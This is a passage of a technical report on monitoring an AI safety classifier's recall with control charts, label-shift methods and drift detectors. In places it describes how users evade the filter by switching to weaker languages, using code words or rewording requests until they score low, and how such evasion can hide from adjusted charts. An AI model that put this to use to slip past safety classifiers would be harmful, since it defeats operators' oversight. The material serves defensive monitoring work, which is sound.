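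Trainee surgeons lost only 2.5% of their patients, and an ordinary CUSUM gave an alarm for their unusually good results in March 1995. It also gave an alarm for one experienced surgeon's unusually bad results just before the end of 1994. Both alarms disappeared after risk adjustment. The adjusted chart took 215 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for a CUSUM of observed minus expected deaths with the same false-alarm rate. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner likewise found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better than a popular display of observed against expected deaths.

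For a safety classifier, a harmful exchange corresponds to the patient and a miss to a death. The expected risk is the probability that the launch version would miss an exchange of that kind. The operator can estimate it from baseline items by logistic regression on language, length, type of harm and whether the request is disguised, for instance as fiction. The regression must exclude the classifier's own harm score. A miss is by definition a score below the threshold, so a model that included the score would predict every miss and the chart would never give an alarm.

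In the example, p is 3% for English and 13% for other languages. With R = 2, a miss adds 0.66 in English and 0.57 in other languages, while a catch subtracts 0.03 and 0.12 respectively. If the 100 weekly test items have the same language mix as the traffic and that mix suddenly changes to the new one, the ordinary CUSUM from the running example gives an alarm about two weeks later, while the adjusted sum still tends downward.

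Even with this adjustment, the false-alarm rate changes with the traffic mix. With a limit of 5, the usual approximation gives one false alarm in 10,600 items for the launch mix and one in 5,700 for the new mix, because the harder items carry more evidence and move the sum further. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) reports the same effect for heart surgery. A chart designed to average 7,500 patients between false alarms averaged 4,342 with an artificial high-risk mix and 12,434 with a low-risk one. Real year-to-year changes in the hospital's mix had a much smaller effect, with averages between 6,713 and 7,974. An operator should therefore set the limit for the current mix, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* proposes for hospitals.

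The expected risks are estimates, and a baseline of 1,000 harmful items would contain about 24 misses in English and 26 in other languages, too few to estimate the effect of many features. Steiner and colleagues resampled their baseline data 1,000 times to see whether errors in the estimated risks mattered. The conclusion about the trainees held, but in some resamples the experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the limit. They also ran a second CUSUM to detect improvements. This would be useful after retraining, because a much-improved classifier could lose most of its gain before a chart with the old expected risks gave an alarm.

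Adjustment can also help when labels come from an unrepresentative source. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that doctors' treatment decisions need not distort a chart that compares patients with the same recorded features, as long as the bias from those decisions stays constant. By the same reasoning, an operator could chart misses from user reports only if how users choose what to report did not change.

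Risk adjustment fails more dangerously when people can influence the risk factors. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries. Steiner and colleagues approve of this because a surgeon could overrate both and so always appear to do better than predicted. Similarly, if users of an AI system switch to another language because the filter is weaker there, a chart adjusted for language treats the extra misses as expected. Because those users are exploiting a real weakness, the operator needs the unadjusted chart as well.

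### Separate charts and a fixed mix

In the formula above, every miss adds the same ln R and every case subtracts an amount that does not depend on the outcome. Therefore, only the total number of misses can move the adjusted chart away from its normal path. If daily misses in English fall from 24 to 8 while those in other languages rise from 26 to 42, the total is still 50 and the chart stays on its normal path. Wu and Apley make a related criticism. They group risk-adjusted charts with error-based drift detectors, which can fail to detect a change that leaves the error rate the same.

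Using a separate chart for each group avoids this cancellation but leaves fewer labels for each chart. The table shows results for 100 harmful items a week, 80 of them in English, when the odds of a miss suddenly double. Every chart has a limit of 5. Together, the two separate charts give a false alarm about once every two years, as often as the single adjusted chart.

| Where the odds double | One adjusted chart | Separate charts |
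|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 2.5 weeks | 4.6 weeks in English, 5.4 in other languages |
| English only | about 6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| Other languages only | about 8 weeks | 5.4 weeks |

Detecting the change takes about 370 labelled items in English and 108 in other languages, because misses are rarer in English. If the mix of test items changed to match the new traffic, only 30 a week would be in English, and the English chart would need 12 weeks to detect the change. With ten languages, ten items a week for each, and miss rates between those of the two groups above, detection would take between 11 and 37 weeks. Separate charts are therefore practical for a few large groups, and the operator should set a quota of test items for each.

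The groups also need their own baselines. Feng and colleagues warn that collecting enough data to set a threshold for every subgroup may delay deployment. In their subgroup charts, they divide each group's sum by its estimated standard deviation so that the sums vary by about the same amount.

Alternatively, the operator can plot one figure for a fixed reference mix. If w is a group's share of harmful traffic in the reference mix and r its current recall,

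standardised recall = Σ w r

With the launch mix as the reference, this is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 87% = 95% both before and after harmful traffic moves to other languages. With n labelled items in each group, the standard error is

√(Σ w² r(1 − r)/n)

The standard error of the reweighted estimate is 2.1 points when 80 of 100 items are in English, but 2.6 when only 30 are, because those 30 items still carry 80% of the weight. Bringing it back to 2.1 points would take about 150 items a week. An operator who chooses the seeded test items can avoid needing the larger sample by keeping the reference mix in every batch.

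The reference mix becomes outdated too. If recall in other languages falls from 87% to 82% after the traffic has moved, overall recall on current traffic falls by 3.5 points, while recall standardised to the launch mix falls by only one point. After a lasting change in traffic, the operator can reasonably adopt a new reference mix if they recalculate the old results with it.

### Reweighting traffic that has no labels

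An operator with no new labels can try to infer current recall from labelled launch data and unlabelled current traffic. Every method for doing this assumes that some property of the launch data still holds in current traffic, but the assumed property differs between methods.

Under covariate shift, where the same inputs still count as harmful, the operator gives each labelled launch exchange an importance weight w(x), its density in current traffic divided by its density at launch. One way to get the weights is to train another model to distinguish current from launch exchanges and use its predicted odds. Then, over the harmful launch exchanges,

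estimated recall = Σ w(x) over those caught / Σ w(x) over all

If the weights reflected the new language mix of harmful traffic, each English item would have a weight of 0.375 and each other item a weight of 3.5. The estimate would be the correct 90%, but the 1,000 launch items would give only as much precision as about 390 equally weighted ones.

In practice, the weights come from all traffic, and only 500 of the 10 million daily exchanges are harmful requests that have moved from English to other languages. If ordinary traffic keeps its old language mix, weights based on language stay close to 1 and the estimate stays near 95%. The assumption fails because a larger share of non-English exchanges is now harmful. User adaptation violates it more severely. If users invent a code word to get past the filter, no labelled exchange from launch contains it, so there is nothing to give more weight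 to. If they use an ordinary word as code, the same text becomes more likely to be harmful than it was at launch.

Under prevalence shift, harmful exchanges look as they did at launch, so recall r and the false-positive rate f stay fixed and the flag rate gives the prevalence:

π = (flag rate − f)/(r − f)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves error bounds for the general version with any number of classes. This version inverts the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. The paper's example is a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray.

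When harmful traffic doubles in the running example, the formula correctly estimates 2,000 harmful exchanges from 5,950 flags. But like the method in *SCARCE*, it assumes constant recall, so the slow decline in recall appears as a fall in harmful traffic. Users who reword blocked requests cause the same error.

The estimate is also fragile when harm is rare. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it. If the operator measures the false-positive rate 10% too low, the launch estimate becomes 1,426 harmful exchanges a day instead of 1,000. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the error bound of Lipton and colleagues requires roughly 200 billion labelled launch exchanges, although this is a worst case and actual errors can be much smaller.

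*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares the prevalence-shift assumption with the assumption of a stable calibration curve, which means that the share of harmful items at each score stays the same. In one simulation, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% while each class kept its old distribution of scores. Wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve gave a prevalence estimate of 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. In another simulation, the calibration curve was stable and the true prevalence was 33%, but the prevalence-shift method gave an estimate of 98% with a weak classifier.

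They also estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022, using scores from Perspective and about 1,150 labelled comments per platform from August 2021. The choice of assumption changed the results more than sampling error did, and late in the year it determined whether Reddit or Twitter appeared more toxic.

Perspective changed in May 2022 and gave many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick calibrated the new version on the same labelled comments. Estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve changed little, while those that assumed prevalence shift dropped sharply. A sudden, lasting fall in toxicity at that moment was unlikely, so they consider a stable calibration curve the better assumption here. They also suggest comparing two independent classifiers, since the assumption under which both give similar estimates is more plausible.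 But if users adapt by rewording harmful requests until they score low, the old curve will underestimate how many low-scoring exchanges are harmful.

### When language and prevalence change together

In the language example, the number of harmful exchanges changes differently in each group, so neither assumption fits. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) calls this sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together in any way, but among exchanges with the same label and the same values of those features, the other features keep their old distribution. Here, language and harmfulness change together, while harmful requests in each language look as they did at launch.

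SEES reweights the launch data to match the current unlabelled data, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It tests different sets of features, so it also indicates which ones have shifted. The answer is unique if the unshifted features differ enough between harmful and harmless exchanges, which requires that at most half of all features shift.

If language is the only shifted feature and the classifier's verdict is the only other one, this amounts to solving the prevalence equation separately in each group. Suppose that 3,240 of the 4,050 daily false flags are in English and 810 in other languages, both before and after the change. English flags fall from 4,016 to 3,531 and other flags rise from 984 to 1,419. The estimates are

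English: (3,531 − 3,240)/0.97 = 300

other languages: (1,419 − 810)/0.87 = 700

This gives the correct overall recall of 90% without any new labels.

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on COVID-19 test data in which they raised the share of positives from 40% to 50% among young people and to 80% among older ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated the change at 16.7 points, the confusion-matrix method at 26.3 and an importance-weighting method at 1.6. On three datasets with real differences between US states or between years, the typical error of SEES was between 1.7 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the other methods. However, one of its two versions did slightly worse than the confusion-matrix method on the insurance data, and both did when only the labels had shifted. Errors also grew as more features shifted.

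An error of two or three points would hide a decline of one point a month, and these datasets had far more positives than a safety classifier's traffic. The method still assumes that recall within each group is constant. Suppose the mix stays as it was at launch, but users find wordings that lower recall in other languages from 87% to 62%. Flags in that group fall from 984 to 934, and the method gives an estimate of about 143 harmful exchanges instead of 200. Its estimate of overall recall rises to 95.5%, although true recall has fallen to 90%.

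### Combining the signals

Checking whether recall has fallen within a group requires labels on recent exchanges. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a labelled chart with an unlabelled one to diagnose the cause of an alarm. When the unlabelled chart detects a change in the inputs, the method starts to reweight the older labelled cases to match current traffic. The labelled chart ranks each new case against the reweighted cases by how badly the model's prediction fits it. If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The chart accumulates evidence that some ranks are more likely than others.

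An alarm only on the unlabelled chart means a harmless covariate shift, and an alarm only on the labelled chart means concept drift. Alarms on both mean a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting, but covariate shift and concept drift can occur together and would also set off both charts. On three datasets, the labelled chart detected concept drift after 116 to 190 cases on average, while an earlier test that tracks errors directly needed 537 to 803 at the same false-alarm rate.

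A chart of inputs across all traffic would hardly react to changes among the 0.01% of exchanges that are harmful. A chart of the languages and topics of confirmed catches is more informative, since the share of catches in other languages rises from 18% to 68% in the example. It still omits new kinds of harm that the classifier never flags. In the table below, the miss rate comes from audit samples or fresh test items that follow current traffic. The adjusted miss rate uses the same data with a risk-adjusted chart or a fixed mix. Several causes can act at once, so each row gives the first explanation to check.

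| Fixed seeded items | Miss rate | Adjusted miss rate | Mix of inputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More misses | Higher | Higher | Unchanged | A fault or change in the classifier, its threshold or the surrounding software |
| Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged | Changed | More traffic of kinds that were already hard at launch, possibly because users moved there to avoid the filter |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher | Changed | Lower recall within groups, hidden by an easier mix |
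| Unchanged | Higher | Higher | Changed | New kinds of input, including rewording to avoid the filter |
| Unchanged | Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Concept drift, a changed judge, or a new harm that the input chart does not cover; relabelling old audit samples tests for a changed judge |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but catches and misses both rise | Unchanged | Unchanged | More harmful traffic of the same kinds |

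## Drift detectors from machine learning compared with control charts

Drift detectors are machine-learning tools for detecting that a classifier has got worse. Researchers built most of them for classifiers that keep learning after deployment, which make a prediction, receive the correct label at once and then update themselves. The detector receives a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and an alarm triggers retraining. An operator could run the same detectors on each week's 100 harmful test items, where every error is a miss.

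### DDM and EDDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After i examples, pᵢ is the share that the classifier has got wrong so far, with standard deviation

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It gives a warning when

pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min

and an alarm when the multiplier reaches 3. The software then trains a new classifier on the examples that have arrived since the warning. Monitoring starts after 30 examples, when the normal approximation becomes usable.

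DDM takes its binomial standard deviation and its limits at two and three standard deviations from Shewhart's chart for proportions, but its baseline is the classifier's best performance so far. A classifier that is still learning should make fewer errors over time, so it has no stable launch period to use as a baseline. DDM also plots the error rate over all past examples, whereas Shewhart's chart plots each batch separately.

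DDM's long average and its stored baseline both cause trouble for a classifier with fixed parameters. The long average makes DDM slow to react. If the miss rate jumps from 5% to 10% after 1,000 test items, DDM needs about 390 more items to give an alarm, ignoring random variation. If the jump comes after 10,000 items, it needs about 960. The CUSUM designed for this jump needs about 240 in both cases. The baseline can also be too low by chance. The first 30 items contain no misses 21% of the time at a miss rate of 5%, and 74% of the time at a miss rate of 1%. The stored miss rate and standard deviation are then both zero, so the next miss sets off an alarm.

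EDDM (Baena-García et al., 2006) measures the number of examples between consecutive errors, much as quality engineers chart rare defects. If p′ is the average distance so far and s′ is the standard deviation of the distances, EDDM divides p′ + 2s′ by its highest past value. It gives a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, say that EDDM detects slow, gradual change better than DDM but needs 30 errors first. At a miss rate of 5%, that takes 600 test items, or six weeks. The average of 30 distances has a standard error of about 18%, so a 10% fall could easily happen by chance, and EDDM has no setting that fixes the rate of such false alarms.

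### The Page-Hinkley test and ECDD

The Page-Hinkley test adds up deviations from the running mean x̄, less a small allowance δ:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ)

The test gives an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest past value by more than λ. Subtracting the lowest past value has the same effect as restarting the sum at zero whenever it goes negative. The test is therefore exactly a one-sided CUSUM if a fixed baseline mean replaces x̄. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) traces both methods to Page's 1954 paper. The CUSUM for a doubling of the miss rate corresponds to δ = 0.022 and λ = 6.7.

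Common software defaults for the Page-Hinkley test are δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. At these settings, the test takes about 1,100 items to detect a jump in the error rate from 5% to 10%, even if the baseline is fixed. That is 11 weeks instead of two. The defaults suit streams with thousands of labels and high error rates. The test has no built-in false-alarm guarantee, but an operator can simulate its average run length, as with any CUSUM.

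Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, kept more of the quality-control method. Their detector, ECDD, is an EWMA of the error stream with a weight of 0.2 on the newest result. It gives an alarm when

Zₜ > p̂ₜ + Lₜσ_Z

where Zₜ is the moving average, p̂ₜ the plain average of all errors so far and σ_Z the standard deviation of Zₜ. The user chooses an average run length. Ross and colleagues simulated the limits that produce it at different error rates and fitted a formula, so the software can adjust Lₜ as p̂ₜ changes. They argue that without such control, five alarms in 500 observations mean little, since a detector that gives a false alarm every 100 observations would produce as many on a stable stream.

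The published formulas cover run lengths of 100, 400 and 1,000 observations and error rates of at least 1%. Even a run length of 1,000 would mean a false alarm every ten weeks on the test items, compared with every 85 weeks for the CUSUM. At an error rate of 5%, the formulas give a limit of 3.65 for a run length of 400 but 1.55 for 1,000. Rarer false alarms need a wider limit, so at least one formula must be wrong, and operators should recalculate the limits by simulation. An EWMA with a weight of 0.2 carries about as much information as an average of nine results, so on single yes-or-no items it responds to two or three misses close together, not to a miss rate that rises slowly over months. The weekly EWMA described earlier avoids this by averaging 100 items into each point.

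### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà. It stores a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than ε at any split, ADWIN drops the older part and reports a change. The usual software sets

ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ′ is the user's error probability δ divided by the logarithm of the window's length. The original proof uses a stricter correction for the number of splits. It guarantees that while the mean is constant, the probability of a false alarm at any one check is at most δ.

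This design does not derive directly from any classical chart. The user does not have to choose a baseline period or a shift size, and after an alarm the window shows roughly when the change happened. On a CUSUM, the last time the sum was zero gives a similar estimate. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each check separately. With the common setting δ = 0.002, it would permit a false alarm every 500 items, but the bound is conservative and false alarms are usually rarer. The conservative bound also slows detection. With 10,000 earlier items in the window, a jump from 5% to 10% takes about 620 items to detect, ignoring random variation.

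A slow decline is harder to detect because its early part enters the reference. Suppose monitoring and the decline both start at launch, and the decline continues beyond five months. Without random variation, the CUSUM with a fixed 5% baseline alarms in week 17, as before. The Page-Hinkley test, a CUSUM with the same allowance and limit but a running mean as its baseline, alarms in week 30, when the miss rate is 12%. DDM alarms in week 28 and ADWIN in week 40. The false-alarm rates of these methods differ, but the two CUSUMs differ only in the baseline, which accounts for the 13 weeks between their alarms.

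### Linear Four Rates

A detector that uses the overall error rate can fail to detect a fall in recall. Wang and Abraham give an example in which recall drops from 75% to 25% but false positives fall by as many as misses rise, so the classifier is still wrong on 20% of examples. Overall error is even less useful on a random sample of the hypothetical service's traffic, because only 50 of the classifier's 4,100 daily errors at launch are misses. If recall falls to 90%, the total rises by about 1%. A higher threshold that adds 50 misses and removes 50 false flags would leave the total unchanged.

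Wang and Abraham's method, Linear Four Rates, tracks four rates from the confusion matrix separately: recall, the share of harmless examples left unflagged, precision, and the share of unflagged examples that are harmless. After each labelled example, the two rates that it affects change by

R ← 0.9R + 0.1 × (1 if the prediction was correct, otherwise 0)

which is an EWMA. The method simulates the distribution of R for a stable classifier and gives an alarm when any rate leaves its bounds. With a significance level of 1 in 10,000 for one rate, false alarms on that rate come about once in 10,000 steps.

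In 100 simulated streams where recall fell from 75% to 25%, Linear Four Rates raised an alarm within 200 steps of the change in 91 streams, while DDM did so in none. Wang and Abraham say they chose the settings to show the advantage of their method, Linear Four Rates, so the size of the gap is not a fair measure of the difference between the two. DDM would still miss this change at any reasonable setting.

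Separate rates are essential for monitoring a safety classifier, but an alarm on any of the four that Linear Four Rates tracks would often be unhelpful. For example, a doubling of harmful traffic changes precision but not recall. When all the test items are harmful, only recall is informative, and Linear Four Rates becomes an EWMA of single results with a weight of 0.1.

### When false alarms cost little

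Ross and colleagues tested two classifiers on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. Accuracy was highest, at 86% and 88%, with an average run length of only 100. With a run length of 1,000, it was one percentage point lower. A false alarm meant losing some training data, but a late alarm left an outdated classifier in use. Wang and Abraham likewise cite earlier findings that false alarms may hurt predictions less than late detection.

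In this setting a detector is part of the training procedure, and nobody has to explain its alarms. An alarm about a safety classifier, however, starts an investigation in which reviewers may have to label hundreds of fresh items, check whether the judge has changed and decide whether to withdraw a release. Singh (2026) warns in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* that engineers may disable a monitor that raises too many alarms.

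Labels are also much scarcer. At 100 test items a week, an operator would need almost nine years to collect as many labels as the electricity data contain. Late labels also delay detection. In *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a monitor took 1,300 examples to detect changes in the input-output relation, and 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 examples late.

Automatic retraining still takes human work if people must supply the labels. In one of Oda's simulations, the inputs changed but the rule for labelling them did not. Retraining after each alarm raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and used 2,000 labels, which is a full week of audit labels for the team in the running example.

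### Changes that leave the error rate alone

The data can change without changing the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions. The loss rises only if traffic moves towards inputs that the classifier handles worse, or if its predictions become less accurate on the inputs it already receives. For example, if harmful requests moved from English to another language and recall was 97% in both, a chart of languages would show a large change, but the miss rate would stay at 3%.

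Researchers disagree about whether a change in the data counts as drift if it doesn't affect the classifier's performance. *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* departs from the usual definition and counts only changes in prediction loss. Ross and colleagues ignore drift that leaves the error rate unchanged because they consider it very rare and harmless to performance. An input change that causes no extra misses should not trigger a rollback of a safety classifier, but a constant error rate can hide a change that will matter later.

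Suppose a classifier assigns a 20% probability of harm to exchanges with either of two slang words, A and B, and flags none of them. The two words are equally common, and at launch 20% of the exchanges with each are harmful. Harmful users then gradually switch from A to B, until 5% of exchanges with A and 35% of exchanges with B are harmful. The classifier is still wrong on 20% of these exchanges overall, so an error chart stays flat. If the trend continues after A has become harmless, errors start to rise.

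A chart of score vectors, the log-likelihood gradients described earlier, can detect this change sooner. Each component of the vector shows whether one parameter should go up or down to make the true label more probable. In logistic regression, the component for feature x is

(y − q)x

where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and q is the predicted probability. For exchanges with word B the component for that word now averages 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.15, and for A it averages −0.15. Both averaged zero at launch.

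The method first appeared in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020). It reduces the EWMA of the whole vector, z, to one number,

T² = (z − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − s̄)

where s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the score vectors in the baseline data. This is a standard multivariate control chart, applied to gradients instead of measurements of a product. The parameters with the largest shifts also give a clue to the cause. Wu and Apley report that in the original comparisons it detected drift better than DDM and EDDM, particularly drift that did not immediately reduce accuracy. The model need not be exactly right, since a new relation between inputs and labels usually moves the best-fitting parameters of an approximate model too.

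The method works only for models with fixed, differentiable parameters, which excludes random forests. It is also hard to apply to large models. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) notes that multivariate charts are hard to set up when the covariance matrix has many unknown entries, and the matrix for only 1,000 parameters has about 500,000. An operator of a classifier with a billion parameters would have to chart only a small part of the model, such as a few combinations of last-layer weights, and would also need a reliable way to set the control limit.

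### What benchmarks found

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point and repeated this 50 times. The changes included relabelling a whole class and reordering the features. In the gradual version, the share of altered examples rose steadily over 500 to 2,500 examples. The classifier received each label immediately and kept learning. For each dataset tested, they tuned the detectors on the other six.

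The table shows results for gradual drift and their range across four kinds of change. GMA and ECDD are versions of the EWMA. SEED and STEPD compare recent results with older ones.

| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Drifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 4–8% | 69–89% |
| ADWIN | 3–10% | 10–34% |
| CUSUM | 2–13% | 2–17% |
| Page-Hinkley | 1–12% | 1–9% |
| ECDD | 0–5% | 1–6% |
| GMA | 7–8% | 100% |
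| SEED | 9–33% | 19–87% |
| STEPD | 11–33% | 19–84% |

Even for the best detectors, at least two alarms in three were false. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the Page-Hinkley test and ECDD have fundamental limitations, because they performed poorly even after tuning. The range of settings tested could also explain the poor results. The search tried no alarm limit below 30 for the Page-Hinkley test or below 50 for the CUSUM, and a limit of 50 requires at least 50 more errors than expected. A classifier that keeps learning may recover before it makes that many. One version of the EWMA gave almost no alarms and the other gave them constantly, so the settings and the form of the baseline probably mattered more than the underlying statistic.

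Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors at default settings on 16 streams and also found gradual drift hardest to detect. ADWIN detected the most drifts but gave more false alarms, while DDM and the Page-Hinkley test were more precise but slower. In a separate test, they ran three detectors on one simulated stream with gradual drift and changed only the classifier. The classifiers included naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive.

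| Classifier | Detector | Examples between false alarms | Average delay, in examples | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

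DDM gave false alarms about 170 times as often with one classifier as with the other, so an operator can't take its false-alarm rate from a published test. At 100 items a week, even ADWIN would take five or six weeks to detect a drift, and that figure excludes the drifts it missed.

Comparisons at default settings also mix the effect of the method with that of its threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that the threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Oda tried to separate the two effects by tuning each detector until it gave no false alarms on stable streams. The simulated streams had 20,000 examples, with an abrupt change halfway through the unstable ones. At default settings, DDM gave false alarms on 80% of the stable streams. No setting that Oda tried eliminated false alarms for DDM or EDDM. The Page-Hinkley test avoided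 false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one family of streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that family. Oda's own monitor made no errors, but the test had only ten streams of each kind and no gradual drift.

None of these benchmarks resembles a safety classifier with fixed parameters, rare harm and a few hundred labels a week. The CUSUM in them used a moving baseline and much higher limits, so the results do not show that a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would fail on such a classifier. For labelled test items, the CUSUM or the weekly EWMA remains the better choice. ADWIN is better for a service that retrains automatically and has plenty of labels.

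The last table compares the methods on test items. The week numbers are based on 100 items a week and a decline that starts at launch, and they don't account for random variation. The methods have different false-alarm rates, so a method with a lower week number is not necessarily better.

| Method | Labels needed | Control of false alarms | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | A batch for each point | Average run length, if the baseline is accurate | Week 26; ignores earlier points |
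| CUSUM | Single items or batches | Average run length, if the baseline is accurate | Week 17; adds up small excesses |
| Weekly EWMA | A batch for each point | Average run length, if the baseline is accurate | Week 13; average lags slightly |
| DDM | Every item, at once | None; depends on early results | Week 28; long average reacts slowly |
| EDDM | Every item, and at least 30 errors | None | Designed for gradual change, but has frequent false alarms |
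| Page-Hinkley test | Every item, at once | None built in; can be simulated | Week 30; running mean absorbs half the rise |
| ECDD | Every item, at once | Average run length of up to 1,000 items in the published version | Responds mainly to clusters of misses |
| ADWIN | Every item, at once | Bound on each check | Week 40; older results include part of the decline |
| Linear Four Rates | Every item, harmful and harmless | Chosen rate for each of four statistics | Separates recall from other errors, but has a short memory |
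| Score-vector chart | Every plotted item, plus the model's gradients | Rate per observation, with a carefully set limit | Fixed baseline; can react before errors increase |

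## What can be monitored without labels

An operator has the text, score and verdict of every exchange immediately and at no extra cost, so charts built from them don't need labels. The simplest chart tracks the flag rate. In the running example, the slow decline lowers daily flags from 5,000 to 4,950 over five months, but other changes can have the same effect.

| Per day | Harmful | Caught | Missed | False flags | All flags |
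|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 4,050 | 5,000 |
| Recall falls to 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,050 | 4,950 |
| Harmful traffic falls by 5% | 947 | 900 | 47 | 4,050 | 4,950 |
| False-positive rate falls by 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 4,000 | 4,950 |

The flag rate depends on prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate, all of which are unknown. More traffic would reduce the random variation in the flag rate but would not show which of the three had changed. Reviewing the flagged exchanges would reveal a fall in false positives but would not distinguish lower recall from lower prevalence, because reviewers would find 900 harmful and 4,050 harmless exchanges in both cases.

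The flag count can also stay level during a much larger failure. Suppose a new kind of harmful exchange appears 1,000 times a day, and the classifier scores every one near zero. Recall halves to 47.5%, but the service still raises 5,000 flags a day. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes the same point about the share of traffic that a classifier blocks, since harm that the classifier misses does not change the number of blocks. A chart of the flag rate is still useful for detecting sudden faults, such as a wrong threshold after a release.

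### Changes in the scores

Unlike verdicts, scores also show when exchanges move towards the threshold without crossing it. A common way to monitor them is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible score x, it compares the share of recent exchanges that score x or less with the same share in the baseline. The test statistic is the largest difference:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_baseline(x)|

Leong ran this test on four safety classifiers. Each run started with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 prompts of one of five kinds, such as paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English) or jailbreaks from public collections. The test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong repeated each combination of classifier, prompt kind and number of scores 20 times, for a total of 800 runs.

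A run counted as a detection if the first alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change gave no alarm. The test detected the change in 86.8% of runs. It gave an alarm in all 800 runs, so the failures were false alarms, not missed changes. The table shows the range of average delays, in prompts, across the five kinds of change.

| Classifier | Parameters | Range of delays | Delay for paraphrases | False alarms on unchanged streams |
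|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86 million | 24–37 | 28 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 86 million | 25–35 | 35 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 28–94 | 70 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 28–86 | 86 | 8.0% |

The two large classifiers took more than twice as long as DeBERTa to register paraphrases, so an operator cannot use a test of one classifier to estimate the delay for another.

Leong tests the alarm by artificially switching to mostly harmful prompts, which shows whether it detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A perfect classifier would give the harmful prompts high scores and set off the alarm almost at once, while a classifier that scored them all like harmless prompts would never set it off. A short delay before the alarm can therefore be a sign that the classifier is working.

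One of the five kinds illustrates this by accident. It was meant to hide harmful passages in long harmless texts, but Leong's software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers saw only harmless material in 200 of the 300 texts. The average delays were still between 25 and 47 prompts.

Because live traffic would rarely change so completely, Leong simulated streams in which only some of the scores came from the new kind of prompt. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when the new prompts made up 20% of the stream. A CUSUM and an EWMA did so at 4%, the lowest share simulated, after about 930 and 920 prompts. At 12%, they needed 88 and 97 prompts, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needed 1,421 and detected the change in only 55% of streams. But the simulated scores followed a truncated normal curve, and each detector started exactly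 when the change occurred.

Even 4% is 400 times the prevalence in the running example. For an average of scores, the number of exchanges needed grows with the inverse square of the share. Detecting a doubling of harmful traffic from the average would take about 150 million exchanges, or 15 days of traffic, even if the harmless scores never drifted. The flag count shows the same doubling within a day or two because it excludes the millions of low scores.

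The slow decline is even harder to detect. It moves 50 exchanges a day across the threshold, which changes D by at most 0.000005. When nothing has changed, D between two days of 10 million exchanges each is still 0.0006 or more about one time in twenty.

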